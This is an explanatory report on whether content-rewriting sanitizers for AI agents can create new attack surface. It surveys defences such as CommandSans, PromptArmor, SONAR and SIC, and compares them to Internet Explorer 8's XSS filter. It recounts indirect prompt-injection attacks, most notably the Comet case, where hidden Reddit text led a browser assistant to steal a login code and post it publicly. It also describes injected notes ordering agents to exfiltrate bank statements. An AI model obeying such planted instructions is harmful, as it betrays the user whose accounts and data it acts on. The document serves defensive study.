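# Can content-rewriting sanitizers for AI agents create new attack surface?

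## What content sanitizers do for AI agents, and two ways a filter can fail

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It calls software functions, known as tools, to do things like search the web, read and send email, edit files or pay bills. Strangers wrote much of the text it reads while working, and a stranger can write text that steers the agent. One defence is a content-rewriting sanitizer, which deletes, masks or rewrites suspect parts of untrusted content before the agent reads it. Web developers have used comparable filters since the 2000s, and some of those filters made safe websites open to attack. Whether the same can happen to agents depends on how agents read and how exactly a filter changes what they read.

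### The agent loop

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state across turns, makes plans, and changes things through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, an agent runs in a loop that starts when the user sets a task. The model picks a tool and fills in the details of the call, and ordinary software executes it. The software then adds the tool output, such as a fetched page, an email or a database record, to the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model picks its next action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the cycle as plan, select tool, execute, update state. It repeats until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses.

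Prompt injection is possible because the model's context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool output as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but nothing enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database a command and a value separately, and the database will then never execute the value. Language models have no such mechanism, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will. Google has likewise said that this is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

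### Indirect prompt injection: the Comet case

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user exploits this gap by planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email.

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described an attack they had staged through Reddit on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. A comment under a post held instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarize the post, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text. Without further action from the user, the assistant followed the comment's instructions. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, triggered a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address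 and code in a Reddit reply, which was enough to take over the Perplexity account.

Browsers have long stopped one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but that protection did not help here because the assistant acted as the user on every site where the user was logged in.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, so they had an interest in the result. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. It shipped a first fix on 27 July, two days after Brave reported the problem, and Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings on 20 August, then tested further and added a note that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack.

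### Where a sanitizer sits

A sanitizer sits between the tool output and the model's context. In Comet's case it would have received the Reddit page and tried to take out the comment's instructions before the model saw them. Removal is only one of the things a developer can do with a suspect passage:

- Pass it on unchanged, and rely on the model or on later checks.
- Label it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes adding reminders around the content that the model should stick to the user's task. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that flag suspected injections and then adjust the model's behaviour.
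- Rewrite it, by deleting the suspect words, masking them or putting a placeholder in their place.
- Withhold the whole item, so that the agent never receives that email or page. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit for developers, supports both this and rewriting: a rule for retrieved text can reject a passage outright or alter it.
- Stop the agent.

A component that takes either of the last two courses is a blocking guardrail. The argument for rewriting content instead rests mostly on the drawbacks of blocking. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all the traffic in a real system is harmless, so a guardrail's false alarms affect users far more often than its correct detections help them. If a detector wrongly flags one sentence in a long email, a blocking guardrail discards the email or stops the whole task, while a sanitizer removes only that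 sentence. The paper's sanitizer therefore removes any instruction addressed to an AI system, malicious or not, and lets the agent continue.

Developers can also leave the text alone and limit what the agent may do after reading it, for instance by refusing payments to accounts the user never named. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines the two approaches by checking where each action is going and rewriting tool output. It keeps the rewriting step because, even after an action is blocked, a model that has read an injection continues to follow the attacker's instructions and neglects the user's task.

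### The web's earlier filters

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a markup language that mixes words to display with scripts to run. Scripts in a bank's page run with the bank's privileges, so they can read what the bank shows the customer and click what the customer could click. A site becomes vulnerable when it copies someone else's text, such as a search term or a comment, into its pages without making it harmless first. An attacker can then supply a script instead, and the visitor's browser will run it as if the site had written it. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Each hole is easy to fix, but Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010) observed in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* that many large sites never fixed all of theirs.

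To protect visitors to those unrepaired sites, Microsoft built an XSS filter into Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Chrome and Safari followed. MBSD's *Information theft attacks abusing browser's XSS filter* (2016) describes such a filter as a best-effort second line of defence, behind the site's own protections. The filters looked for scripts that appeared in both the browser's request and the returned page, since a match suggested that the site had echoed an attacker's text. When a filter found a match, the browser either disabled the suspect part of the page or refused to show the page. Agent developers now face the same choice between rewriting and blocking. According to Can I use's *HTTP header*, a compatibility table, Edge dropped support for the filter's control setting after version 16, Chrome after version 77 and Safari after version 15.3.

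HTML sanitizers do a different job, on the website's side. A webmail service has to display headings, links and pictures in messages that outsiders wrote in HTML, so it cannot strip all the markup. A sanitizer keeps the elements it classifies as safe, drops scripts and anything that could start one, and passes the cleaned markup to the browser. It is usually a main defence, because without it the attacker's script would run.

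Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, likens prompt injection to XSS because both attacks blur the line between data and instructions. David C accepts the surface likeness but warns against relying on it. A browser treats scripts and display text differently, so there is a definite answer to whether it will run the text a web filter checks, though that answer may be hard to compute. An agent sanitizer has to judge whether a sentence will cause a model to act, and no specification settles that. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

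### Bypasses and filter-created vulnerabilities

Bates and colleagues found that attackers could easily bypass the browser filters of 2010 and, worse, that some of the filters could introduce vulnerabilities into sites that had none. These two failures call for different responses.

A bypass is an attack that gets past a filter and would also have worked without it. If a sanitizer misses the instructions in a web page, the agent reads what it would have read anyway, and the user is no worse off than with no filter, apart from false confidence. False confidence can be harmful, for example if a developer gives an agent access to a mailbox because a sanitizer is in place. The remedy is to improve the filter or trust it less, since removing it wouldn't stop the attack. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, applied this reasoning in its documentation and logged bypasses of its XSS filter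 as functional issues, not security bugs.

A filter-created vulnerability is an attack that works only because the filter is there. MDN's *X-XSS-Protection header*, a reference page for web developers, gives an example in which a filter removes a harmless script and so causes unsafe code elsewhere on the page to run. With this kind of vulnerability, a stricter filter may increase the risk, and removing the filter is a real option. When Google proposed removing Chrome's filter in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Sepez (2019) listed both kinds of failure among the reasons. There were many ways to bypass the filter, and the filter itself let information leak between sites.

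Repeating the attack with the filter switched off distinguishes a bypass from a vulnerability the filter created. A bypass still succeeds, while an attack that relies on a filter-created vulnerability fails. "Attack" here has a broad meaning that includes getting a sanitizer to delete a genuine warning from an email, which harms the user through the filter even if the agent never sends any money.

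The test takes more work with agents than with browsers. A browser normally handles the same page the same way each time, but a language model may follow an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. One successful attack with the filter on and one failed attack with it off therefore prove little, so a tester has to repeat both runs and compare success rates.

### The measurements, and AgentDojo

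Most published results on agent defences come from *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to test agents that use tools on untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, so the workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 pairs. The four settings together make 629 test cases. The current version has over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

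In each case the benchmark plants the attack where outside text would naturally appear, for example in an email body. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too. They report three quantities:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal.
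- Benign utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent still completes the user's task, without harmful side effects, while an injection is present.

A false positive is harmless content that a defence treats as an attack. AgentDojo does not count these directly, but they show up as lost utility. Das and colleagues' results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack show how badly ASR can mislead on its own:

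| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| Detector that blocks the agent | 7.22% | 7.80% | 0.00% |
| CommandSans, stronger version | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |

The blocking detector had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but the agent it protected finished only 7 of 97 tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same problem with a different detector, which aborted the agent whenever it flagged anything suspicious and raised too many false alarms.

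An ASR also depends on who is attacking and what counts as success. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, one that refines its attempts against the defence it faces, with 100 tries per environment. It still called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. Lim and colleagues count only injections that send something to a target the user never named. Comparing defences within one paper is therefore safer than comparing them across several.

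None of these numbers separates the two failures. With a sanitizer in place, the ASR adds together the attacks that would have worked anyway and the attacks that work only because of the sanitizer:

ASR with filter = bypasses + filter-created successes

ASR without filter = bypasses + attacks the filter prevented

Bypasses count towards the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without the sanitizer, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The fall from 34.67% to 3.48% therefore means that CommandSans prevented more attacks than it created, by about 31 percentage points. Leaving aside chance variation between runs, it could have created attacks in anywhere from zero to 3.48% of cases, and only a case-by-case comparison would show how many. New attacks could more easily outweigh the benefit for models that already resist injections well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ASR of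 4.95% in the same experiment with no defence, so a sanitizer could have prevented attacks in at most 4.95% of cases.

The filter probably caused almost no successful attacks in that experiment, but the attack used was unlikely to expose such failures. It is a generic message urging the agent to do the attacker's task first, and is not designed to make a sanitizer misbehave. AgentDojo may also understate the harm sanitizers do by accident. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent sometimes needs to follow those instructions to finish its task, and a sanitizer that deletes every instruction addressed to an AI would delete them too.

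## How agent sanitizers find and rewrite suspected instructions

A sanitizer has to pick an attacker's instructions out of text that may also contain many legitimate requests. In an invented email from the CommandSans paper, for example, a man named Julien asks John to mail an application to Julien's office, pay Julien by the end of the week, and email him the receipt. Below that is a note with instructions for an email assistant to summarize the bank statements in the inbox and send them to an outside address. John needs to know about the requests addressed to him, and he may want his agent to carry them out, but the note is an attack. Published sanitizers differ in how they would find the note and how much of the rest of the email they would change.

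### Fixed rules

The simplest sanitizers make no attempt to understand the text. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* documents one that runs in the software connecting AI agents to Zscaler's network-security products. (That software is a server for the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a widely used standard for linking agents to tools.) The products contain free-text fields, such as the description of a rule or the name of a location, and anyone with administrator access can write in them. The server puts every string in every tool result through three stages:

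1. It removes characters that people can't see, such as zero-width characters and the control codes that reverse the direction of text on a screen. Tabs and line breaks stay.
2. It removes HTML tags and comments and keeps the printable text. It also simplifies Markdown, a lightweight notation for formatting. An image becomes its text description, so the image's web address never reaches the agent, and a link becomes ordinary words followed by the address.
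3. It checks the labels on blocks of code. A label normally names a programming language. If it contains a word like "system" or "user", which could make the block look like a message from the developer or the user, the server changes the label to "text" and leaves the code alone.

The names of data fields are exempt, because other software looks up values by those names and would break if they changed.

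All of this targets hidden or disguised instructions. Instructions in plain words pass through, and Zscaler says the model has to handle them. Julien's email contains no markup or invisible characters, so all of it, including the note, would reach the agent unchanged.

A developer can read fixed rules and work out exactly what they will do to any input, but the rules can still damage harmless text. For example, a rule that removes zero-width characters can corrupt text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which use them in ordinary spelling.

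### Tagging every word addressed to an AI

CommandSans replaces the rules with a trained classifier. Das and colleagues started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model with 279 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It is an encoder, so it can't write text. The classifier labels each token in a passage by whether it belongs to an instruction for an AI system. Software then deletes the tokens labeled as instructions and joins the rest. The classifier processes passages longer than 512 tokens in overlapping windows.

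The classifier learned the distinction from examples. Das and colleagues took 2,000 samples from a public dataset of tool calls and 2,000 from a dataset of ordinary requests to language models, and had GPT-4 mark every instruction directed at an AI. Their guidelines define "instruction" broadly, to include commands, questions, polite requests, descriptions of tools, and statements about what the assistant is or how it should behave. They exclude quoted examples of prompts and text that is clearly meant for a person. The researchers checked 100 samples from each labelling run by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% on average.

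None of those 4,000 samples contains an attack. This makes the training data easier to collect, since realistic injections are hard to find and ordinary requests are plentiful. The classifier also doesn't have to determine whether an instruction is malicious, which often depends on who sent it and why. The stronger version, CommandSans*, adds injections inside about 5,400 synthetic tool outputs. Its training text also contains random extra characters and HTML tags, so that the classifier learns to handle broken-up words.

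In the paper's annotated copy of Julien's email, the marked text begins just after the word "Note:" and runs to the end of that paragraph. If CommandSans labels the email the same way, the agent will receive the greeting, both requests to John, the word "Note:" with nothing after it, and Julien's name. The published design deletes the marked words, so the empty note is the agent's only sign that anything is missing.

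The small model is a deliberate choice, because a model that can follow instructions might follow the ones in the text it is checking. Security researchers call an attack on both the filtering model and the agent behind it a second-order attack, and Das and colleagues show one succeeding against GPT-4 when it does this same tagging job. A small encoder can still mislabel text, and an attacker can try to make it do so. But the encoder can't add words, so the output is always a subset of the original words in their original order.

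### Detecting an injection and cutting it out

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf, general-purpose language model to check whether a tool output contains an injected prompt. If the model flags one, it copies out the suspected passage, and ordinary code finds that passage in the original and deletes it. The rest of the output reaches the agent word for word.

The guardrail model can also take the user's task into account. A polite, harmless-looking instruction may still be suspicious if it is unrelated to that task, and a general-purpose model can detect the mismatch. The guardrail can be the same model that runs the agent. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that follows an injection while working on a task may still detect one when a developer prompts it to check. GPT-3.5, an older model, couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection", so the researchers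 added a definition to its instructions.

Language models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy a passage, and an exact search for the text to delete would then find nothing. The code therefore builds a search pattern that matches the words the model returned, in order, with any characters in between. This tolerates copying errors, but the code also deletes whatever lies between the matched words.

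Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, keep text-generating models out of the filter altogether. Their system, SONAR, uses natural language inference. An inference model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. SONAR splits the untrusted text into sentences and compares each sentence S with the user's instruction I in both directions:

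compatibility a = P(I implies S) − P(I contradicts S)

override pressure c = P(S contradicts I)

A request to summarize a document neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about a company's revenue, so that sentence's compatibility is near zero. A sentence telling the model to drop the summary and do something else should contradict the request, so that sentence should have a low *a* and a high *c*.

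Typical values vary from one document to another. SONAR therefore converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the document's average, and adds the two:

suspicion = z(c) + z(−a)

A sentence becomes a "seed" if its suspicion score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's mean. In an example from Datta and colleagues, the sentences in a technical manual have contradiction scores of about 0.02. A fixed cutoff of 0.50 would miss an injected sentence scoring 0.20, even though its score is about ten times that of the sentences around it.

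Some injected commands, such as an order to answer in German during a translation, don't contradict the user's task. To catch these, SONAR also uses the inference model to score whether each sentence is an instruction or command, and makes the sentence a seed if the score is 0.5 or higher. This check ignores whom the command is for. Julien's requests to John are also commands, so SONAR could easily mark them along with the note.

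SONAR then works outwards from the seeds, marking neighbouring sentences that fit poorly with the user's task, and deletes everything from the first marked sentence to the last. This can remove harmless sentences in between, which Datta and colleagues prefer to leaving fragments of an injection. SONAR also removes nearby sentences with strong links to a seed, and some text that follows a false signal that the task is finished. It joins the remaining sentences in their original order. If it has marked every sentence, it keeps the least suspicious one.

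When no sentence stands out, SONAR still takes the highest-scoring one as a seed. So, as the procedure is written, any text of two or more sentences loses at least one, even if nobody has attacked it. Datta and colleagues accept this because one sentence rarely matters in a longer text, but in an email as short as Julien's, the lost sentence could be the one with the deadline.

### Watching where a model's attention goes

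*PISanitizer* deliberately has its filter model follow instructions in the untrusted text, rather than guarding against this. As a language model produces each token, it gives a numerical weight, called attention, to every earlier token. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an instruction that a model is obeying should get high attention weights. They give the untrusted text to a separate model and tell it to do whatever the text says. The model generates a single token, which nothing acts on, and the software uses the attention between that token and each token of the text.

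A model has many layers, each with several attention "heads" that compute their own weights. For every token in the text, PISanitizer averages the weights over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average. It uses the highest because many layers carry little information about the instruction, and averaging over all of them would drown out the ones that do. The software then:

- smooths the scores along the text, since the words of an instruction normally stand together;
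- finds the peaks, and merges peaks that lie close to each other;
- deletes the words around the highest group of peaks, provided that its score exceeds a set threshold.

Each pass removes at most one group. An attacker may have planted several instructions, so the software repeats the process until a pass removes nothing or it has made five passes. Unlike SONAR, it leaves the text unchanged if no group exceeds the threshold.

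Geng and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for an attacker, because the more forcefully an instruction makes a model obey, the more attention it attracts and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. The argument depends on the sanitizer's model and the agent's model, which may be different, responding to instructions in much the same way. It also depends on the text being data with no legitimate instructions of its own, which Geng and colleagues say is generally true in practice. But Julien's email contains legitimate instructions, as does most work email.

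A related system, Rennervate, avoids the first condition by using the attention of the agent's own model. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that classifies each token from these attention patterns. Rennervate then deletes the flagged tokens and turns the rest back into text. The developer needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give. PISanitizer can sanitize input for a closed model because it uses a separate open model.

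### Writing the text afresh

Systems that delete suspect passages leave the agent with the rest of the original text. The Tool-Output Firewall in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a new text.

The full design filters both the tool's input and its output. Before the tool runs, one language model removes from the agent's call any private information that the task doesn't require. After the tool runs, another model receives the tool output, the user's task and the details of the call. It rewrites the output without the suspected injection and explains what it removed. The agent receives only the rewritten version.

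PromptArmor's model must identify a passage for code to cut, whereas the filter by Bhagwatkar and colleagues regenerates the text. They think this makes their filter less dependent on an attack's surface form. They describe it as a model with limited privileges. It turns one text into another and calls no tools, so a second-order attack on it can't directly send an email or make a payment.

Such an attack could affect the wording that the agent reads. Even without an attacker, the model writes every name, date and account number in the new version, and the published procedure has no step that compares them with the original. This applies to harmless tool outputs too, since all outputs go through the filter. If the model drops a digit from an invoice, the agent has nothing to check it against.

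### Rewriting until the checks pass

Soft Instruction Control (SIC), described in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), is designed on the assumption that any single rewrite may fail. It inspects the incoming text, then rewrites, masks or removes any instructions it finds, and inspects the result again. It repeats this until it finds no more instructions or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If instructions remain at that point, the agent halts.

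*No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, sets out the steps for a version with one round of rewriting:

1. Software adds a known test sentence to the end of the tool output. It is a harmless order to clean the windows.
2. A rewriter model removes the instructions from the whole text. Its prompt tells it to ignore any instructions aimed at itself, and to keep formatting such as lists and blocks of code.
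3. Software looks for the test sentence in the result. If the sentence is still there, the system treats the rewriter as compromised and halts the agent.
4. If the sentence is gone, a detector model checks the rewritten text for remaining instructions. A positive answer also halts the agent.
5. If both checks pass, the agent receives the rewritten text.

Under the prompt, the rewriter should also take information that could be mistaken for an instruction and restate it as plain information. For example, "Pay by Friday" could become a statement that payment is due on Friday. The agent would still learn the deadline, which it would miss if a filter deleted the sentence.

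The test sentence works well for catching a rewriter that has stopped removing instructions, for example because something in the text caused it to return everything unchanged. It is less useful when the rewriter removes the test sentence but misses something subtler, which is why the detector runs next. Both checks look only for leftover instructions, not for missing content, so a rewriter that returned an empty page would pass.

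SIC also has some of the drawbacks of blocking. Once a check fails, it acts as a blocking guardrail, so a false alarm from the detector ends the user's task.

### Keeping only what the task needs

The designs described so far try to find harmful content in a text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) instead has the model specify in advance what data it needs, and everything else is dropped. Tools tend to return more than the agent needs. For example, an agent that wants someone's email address may call a contacts tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address and a comments field, any of which could hold an injection.

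When the agent decides to call a tool, the parsing module prompts the model to specify which data it expects back, in what format, and within what limits. A date might have to follow a fixed pattern, or an age might have to be between 0 and 120. Once the tool result arrives, the model extracts only those values. The model is instructed to ignore any commands in the result, invent nothing, and write "None" for any value it can't find. The agent receives only the extracted values. Because the model specifies the data before it sees the result, an injection in that result can't change which fields it requests.

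Suppose John asks his agent when Julien's payment is due. The model would request a deadline, and the agent would receive only "the end of this week", not the note or the rest of the email. If the model had required the deadline as a calendar date, it would have to work one out or return "None", because the email doesn't contain one.

Parsing helps much less when the task needs the whole text, as when John wants a summary of the email. For such cases, Yu and colleagues added a second module, which gives the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text goes through unchanged. If it does, the module either rejects the text or gives the model the call it made and has it remove the words that triggered it. With Julien's email, an attempt to send out the bank statements would set off the module. An attempt to pay Julien might also set it off, even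 though John needs to see that request.

A value can also be false even when its format is correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would let through a false email address that an attacker had planted where the agent expected a real one. The agent would then make the tool call the user wanted, but with the wrong recipient.

### What each design has to trust

| Design | What finds the suspect text | Does the filter see the user's task? | Can it add new wording? |
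|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's rules | Fixed patterns | No | Only a replacement label |
| CommandSans | Small trained classifier | No | No |
| PromptArmor | General-purpose language model | It can | No |
| SONAR | Inference model and fixed formulas | Yes | No |
| PISanitizer | Attention inside a language model | No | No |
| Tool-Output Firewall | General-purpose language model | Yes | Yes |
| SIC | Language model, then two checks | Not in the published prompt | Yes |
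| Tool-result parsing | Language model with a list of expected fields | It sees the tool call, or the whole conversation | Yes |

Fixed rules depend on someone having listed the relevant tricks. The list is short enough to inspect, and its gaps are predictable. A classifier like the one in CommandSans depends on training examples that resemble what the agent will encounter, and on the text showing whether an instruction is meant for people or for AI systems. Julien's note is explicitly addressed to an assistant, but many sentences don't indicate whom they are for. SONAR needs no training on attacks, but it relies on attacks being unusual within the surrounding document.

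Language models are better at working out what a sentence is for, but they can also fail in more ways than the other components. A filter built on one is open to prompt injection, just as the agent is. Most of these designs therefore restrict how the model's output is used. PromptArmor uses it only to select words for deletion, and PISanitizer discards it and keeps the attention weights. SIC tests the rewritten text before the agent sees it, and parsing fixes the list of fields in advance. The Tool-Output Firewall gives its model the most freedom, so it relies most on the model being right.

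Access to the user's task is a separate advantage for a filter. If John tells his agent to follow the steps in an email from his bank's support team, and one of those steps is addressed to the agent, a filter that is given his request has a reason to keep that step. CommandSans doesn't use the request, but Das and colleagues count this independence from context as a strength because the classifier doesn't need to be adjusted for each application.

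## When an edit makes safe content dangerous

When a sanitizer deletes or replaces part of a text, the agent receives a text that nobody wrote. Usually this is the original without the harmful part, but an edit can also make safe content dangerous. The best-known example is the XSS filter in Internet Explorer 8, which could make a secure web page run an attacker's script by changing one character. Microsoft had publicly described this danger before it released the finished browser.

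### How Internet Explorer 8 edited pages

David Ross, a Microsoft security engineer, explained the design in *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* in August 2008. The filter targeted reflected XSS, in which an attacker puts a script in a link and the site copies the script from the browser's request into the page it sends back. The filter therefore had one stage for the request and another for the page.

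In the first stage, the filter checked the web address and any form data that the browser was sending to another site against heuristics, which are patterns that match typical ingredients of an attack. One heuristic matched a script tag (the markup that starts a script) that names a file to load. A match didn't show that an attack had worked, because the site might not copy the text into its page. The filter turned each match into a signature, a search pattern for finding the same text in the page. Web servers often drop or convert characters when they copy text, so the signatures had to be loose. The one for script tags kept the letters, digits and angle brackets, and allowed up to ten arbitrary characters in place of anything else.

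In the second stage, the filter searched the returned page for each signature. If it found one, it "neutered" the suspected script by replacing one or more preselected characters with "#". In a script tag it replaced the "r", and the script didn't run because browsers don't recognize "sc#ipt" as a script tag. The filter left the rest of the page unchanged and notified the user of the edit in a bar at the top. If the first stage had produced no signatures, the filter didn't scan or edit the page.

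Microsoft wanted a filter that did not "break the web" and caused little or no disruption to harmless pages. Ross ruled out several simpler approaches on those grounds. Dropping all punctuation from requests would have been overbearing, and changing the requests could have left corrupted data on websites' servers. Asking users whether a script was safe would not have worked because they couldn't answer. If the filter had blocked whole pages, every false alarm would have taken away a page instead of a character. Das and colleagues make a similar argument for editing tool outputs.

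### How one character can change the rest of a page

In the same post, Ross warned that a badly chosen neuter character could defeat the purpose of the filter. His example was a filter that neutered quote marks. An attacker could deliberately trigger a match so that the filter destroyed a quote mark on the page, allowing an XSS attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

An edit can make safe HTML dangerous because browsers read HTML from start to finish and interpret each character according to what came before it. HTML tags can have attributes, which are named settings such as the description of a picture, and their values are normally in quote marks. Inside the quote marks, a word like "script" is just text. If an edit removes the closing mark, the browser treats everything up to the next quote mark as part of the value. It may then read text that the author put inside quotes as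 being outside them, where it can act as markup or code.

A careful website makes outside text safe for the exact place where it will appear, because the characters that are dangerous inside a quoted value differ from those inside a script. The site can do this correctly and still become vulnerable if something later changes how the browser interprets that place.

Bates and colleagues call this "parse tree divergence". The browser builds a different structure from the one the page's author intended, so it may treat data as code and code as data. They attribute the problem to the filter editing the page before the browser parsed it, which made the effect on the rest of the page hard to predict.

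Microsoft also asked Amit Klein, a security researcher at Trusteer, for an outside opinion. He reviewed the design by questioning Ross, without access to the filter. In *Ruminations on Microsoft's IE8 XSS Filter*, Klein (2008) expected people to find flaws in the filter. But he reasoned that a successful attack was now much less likely, because it would need a flaw in the website and a matching flaw in the filter.

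That is a good argument about bypasses, but it doesn't cover an attack that needs no flaw in the website. Klein came closer to this problem when he worried that a malicious site could use the filter to switch off scripts on someone else's page, though Ross replied that browsers already offered a way to do that.

### The attack on well-built sites

Microsoft released the finished browser in March 2009. That autumn, security researchers David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava told the company that the filter could create XSS. They presented their findings at the Black Hat Europe conference in April 2010, after Microsoft had fixed the main flaw.

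The main attack needed a site that placed text from an outsider inside a properly quoted attribute. This is common and normally safe. For example, a search page might do it to keep the visitor's search term in the search box. The attacker chose text that would trigger the filter, and the filter's edit then let part of that text run as a script.

According to Microsoft's security bulletin MS10-002 (2010), the cause was that the browser sometimes disabled an attribute "in otherwise appropriately filtered response data", meaning data that the website had filtered correctly.

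Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* listed Google, Wikipedia, Digg, Twitter and Microsoft's own Bing among the sites the researchers could compromise. Prince (2010), in *Microsoft to Update XSS Filter to Address Black Hat Attack*, also gave Twitter and Google as examples of sites that would otherwise have been safe. In an interview for Dark Reading's *IE 8 Security Features Could Be Turned Against Users, Researchers Say*, Lindsay noted the irony of using a security filter to attack "sites that take security seriously".

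MS10-002 calls the flaw an "XSS filter bypass vulnerability", but it was a filter-created vulnerability in the sense used here. Microsoft's own severity ratings support this. The flaw applied to Internet Explorer 8 and not to versions 5.01, 6 or 7, none of which had the filter. The public catalogue entry for the flaw, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2009-4074*, likewise describes attacks on websites with "no inherent XSS vulnerabilities". (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.)

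The damage seems to have been small. The victim had to click a link, and Microsoft rated the flaw moderate on desktop versions of Windows and low on server versions. When it issued the bulletin, it had no reports of anyone using the attack against customers.

### The patches and the second flaw

Microsoft needed several updates to deal with the problem. MS10-002, published on 21 January 2010, stopped the filter from wrongly disabling attributes. MS10-018 followed on 30 March, and Ross counted it as a second step against the same class of attack. Blocking had been unacceptable as a rule for the whole web, but that month Microsoft also let individual sites tell Internet Explorer 8 to block their pages, instead of editing them, when the browser detected an attack.

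A second flaw remained at the time of the conference. NIST's *CVE-2010-1489* (2010) attributes it to the filter incorrectly disabling script tags, and again the websites needed no vulnerability of their own. When the filter altered a script tag, the browser no longer recognised the start of the script and could read the code that followed as HTML. Some sites store visitors' text inside their scripts and make it safe for that setting, but the same text could be dangerous when read as HTML.

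Ross wrote in *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter* (April 2010) that Microsoft had struggled to find real sites with this second problem, whereas the first had affected high-profile ones. Lindsay similarly described the remaining case as very rare in a reply to Blue Taxes's *IE8's XSS Filter Exposes Sites To XSS Attacks* (2010), a post on the technology site Slashdot. He said that, as far as he and Vela Nava knew, the January patch had fixed the main vulnerability.

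Ross promised a fix in June. On 8 June, Microsoft published MS10-035, which changed how the filter handled HTML elements. Microsoft changed the filter again in a later bulletin, MS10-053.

The second flaw involved the "r" in "script", which Ross had used as an example of a neuter character in the same 2008 post that warned against quote marks. An "r" doesn't open or close anything by itself, but this one was part of a tag that determined how the browser read the text after it, so breaking the tag had the effect Ross had feared from breaking a quote. Microsoft therefore couldn't make neutering safe just by listing dangerous characters. It also had to consider each character's role on the page, and a filter that edits a page before the browser parses it has limited information about that.

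In Microsoft's *Creating XSS*, an undated post, Ross acknowledged that neutering for one heuristic had "actually enabled XSS". He wrote that the filter had always depended on leaving alone any characters that could change the context, and that the bug behind MS10-002 was a less obvious version of the quote-mark problem. He also pointed out that Microsoft could choose a different response for each heuristic, so if neutering proved unsafe for one pattern, the filter could block any page where it found that pattern and still edit pages for the others.

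### Who gained from the filter

In April 2010, Ross maintained that the protection was worth the risk in most cases. He was probably right for the web as a whole, because many sites had XSS holes and there was little sign that anyone had exploited the filter's own flaws. Bates and colleagues confirmed 145 holes that were still open in a sample from a single public list.

But while the filter partly protected sites with XSS holes, it exposed sites without them to a new attack. According to Bates and colleagues, Google, YouTube and Blogger turned the filter off through a setting sent with their pages, because they preferred to rely on their own defences. Lindsay and Vela Nava recommended that other sites do the same until Microsoft had finished its patches. They also advised developers to make visitors' text safe even if a browser read it in the wrong context, which is a lot to ask of a site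 that was already secure. Security researchers ridiculed the filter at the Pwnie Awards, which recognise both good and bad work, for having exposed secure sites "for nearly a year after release".

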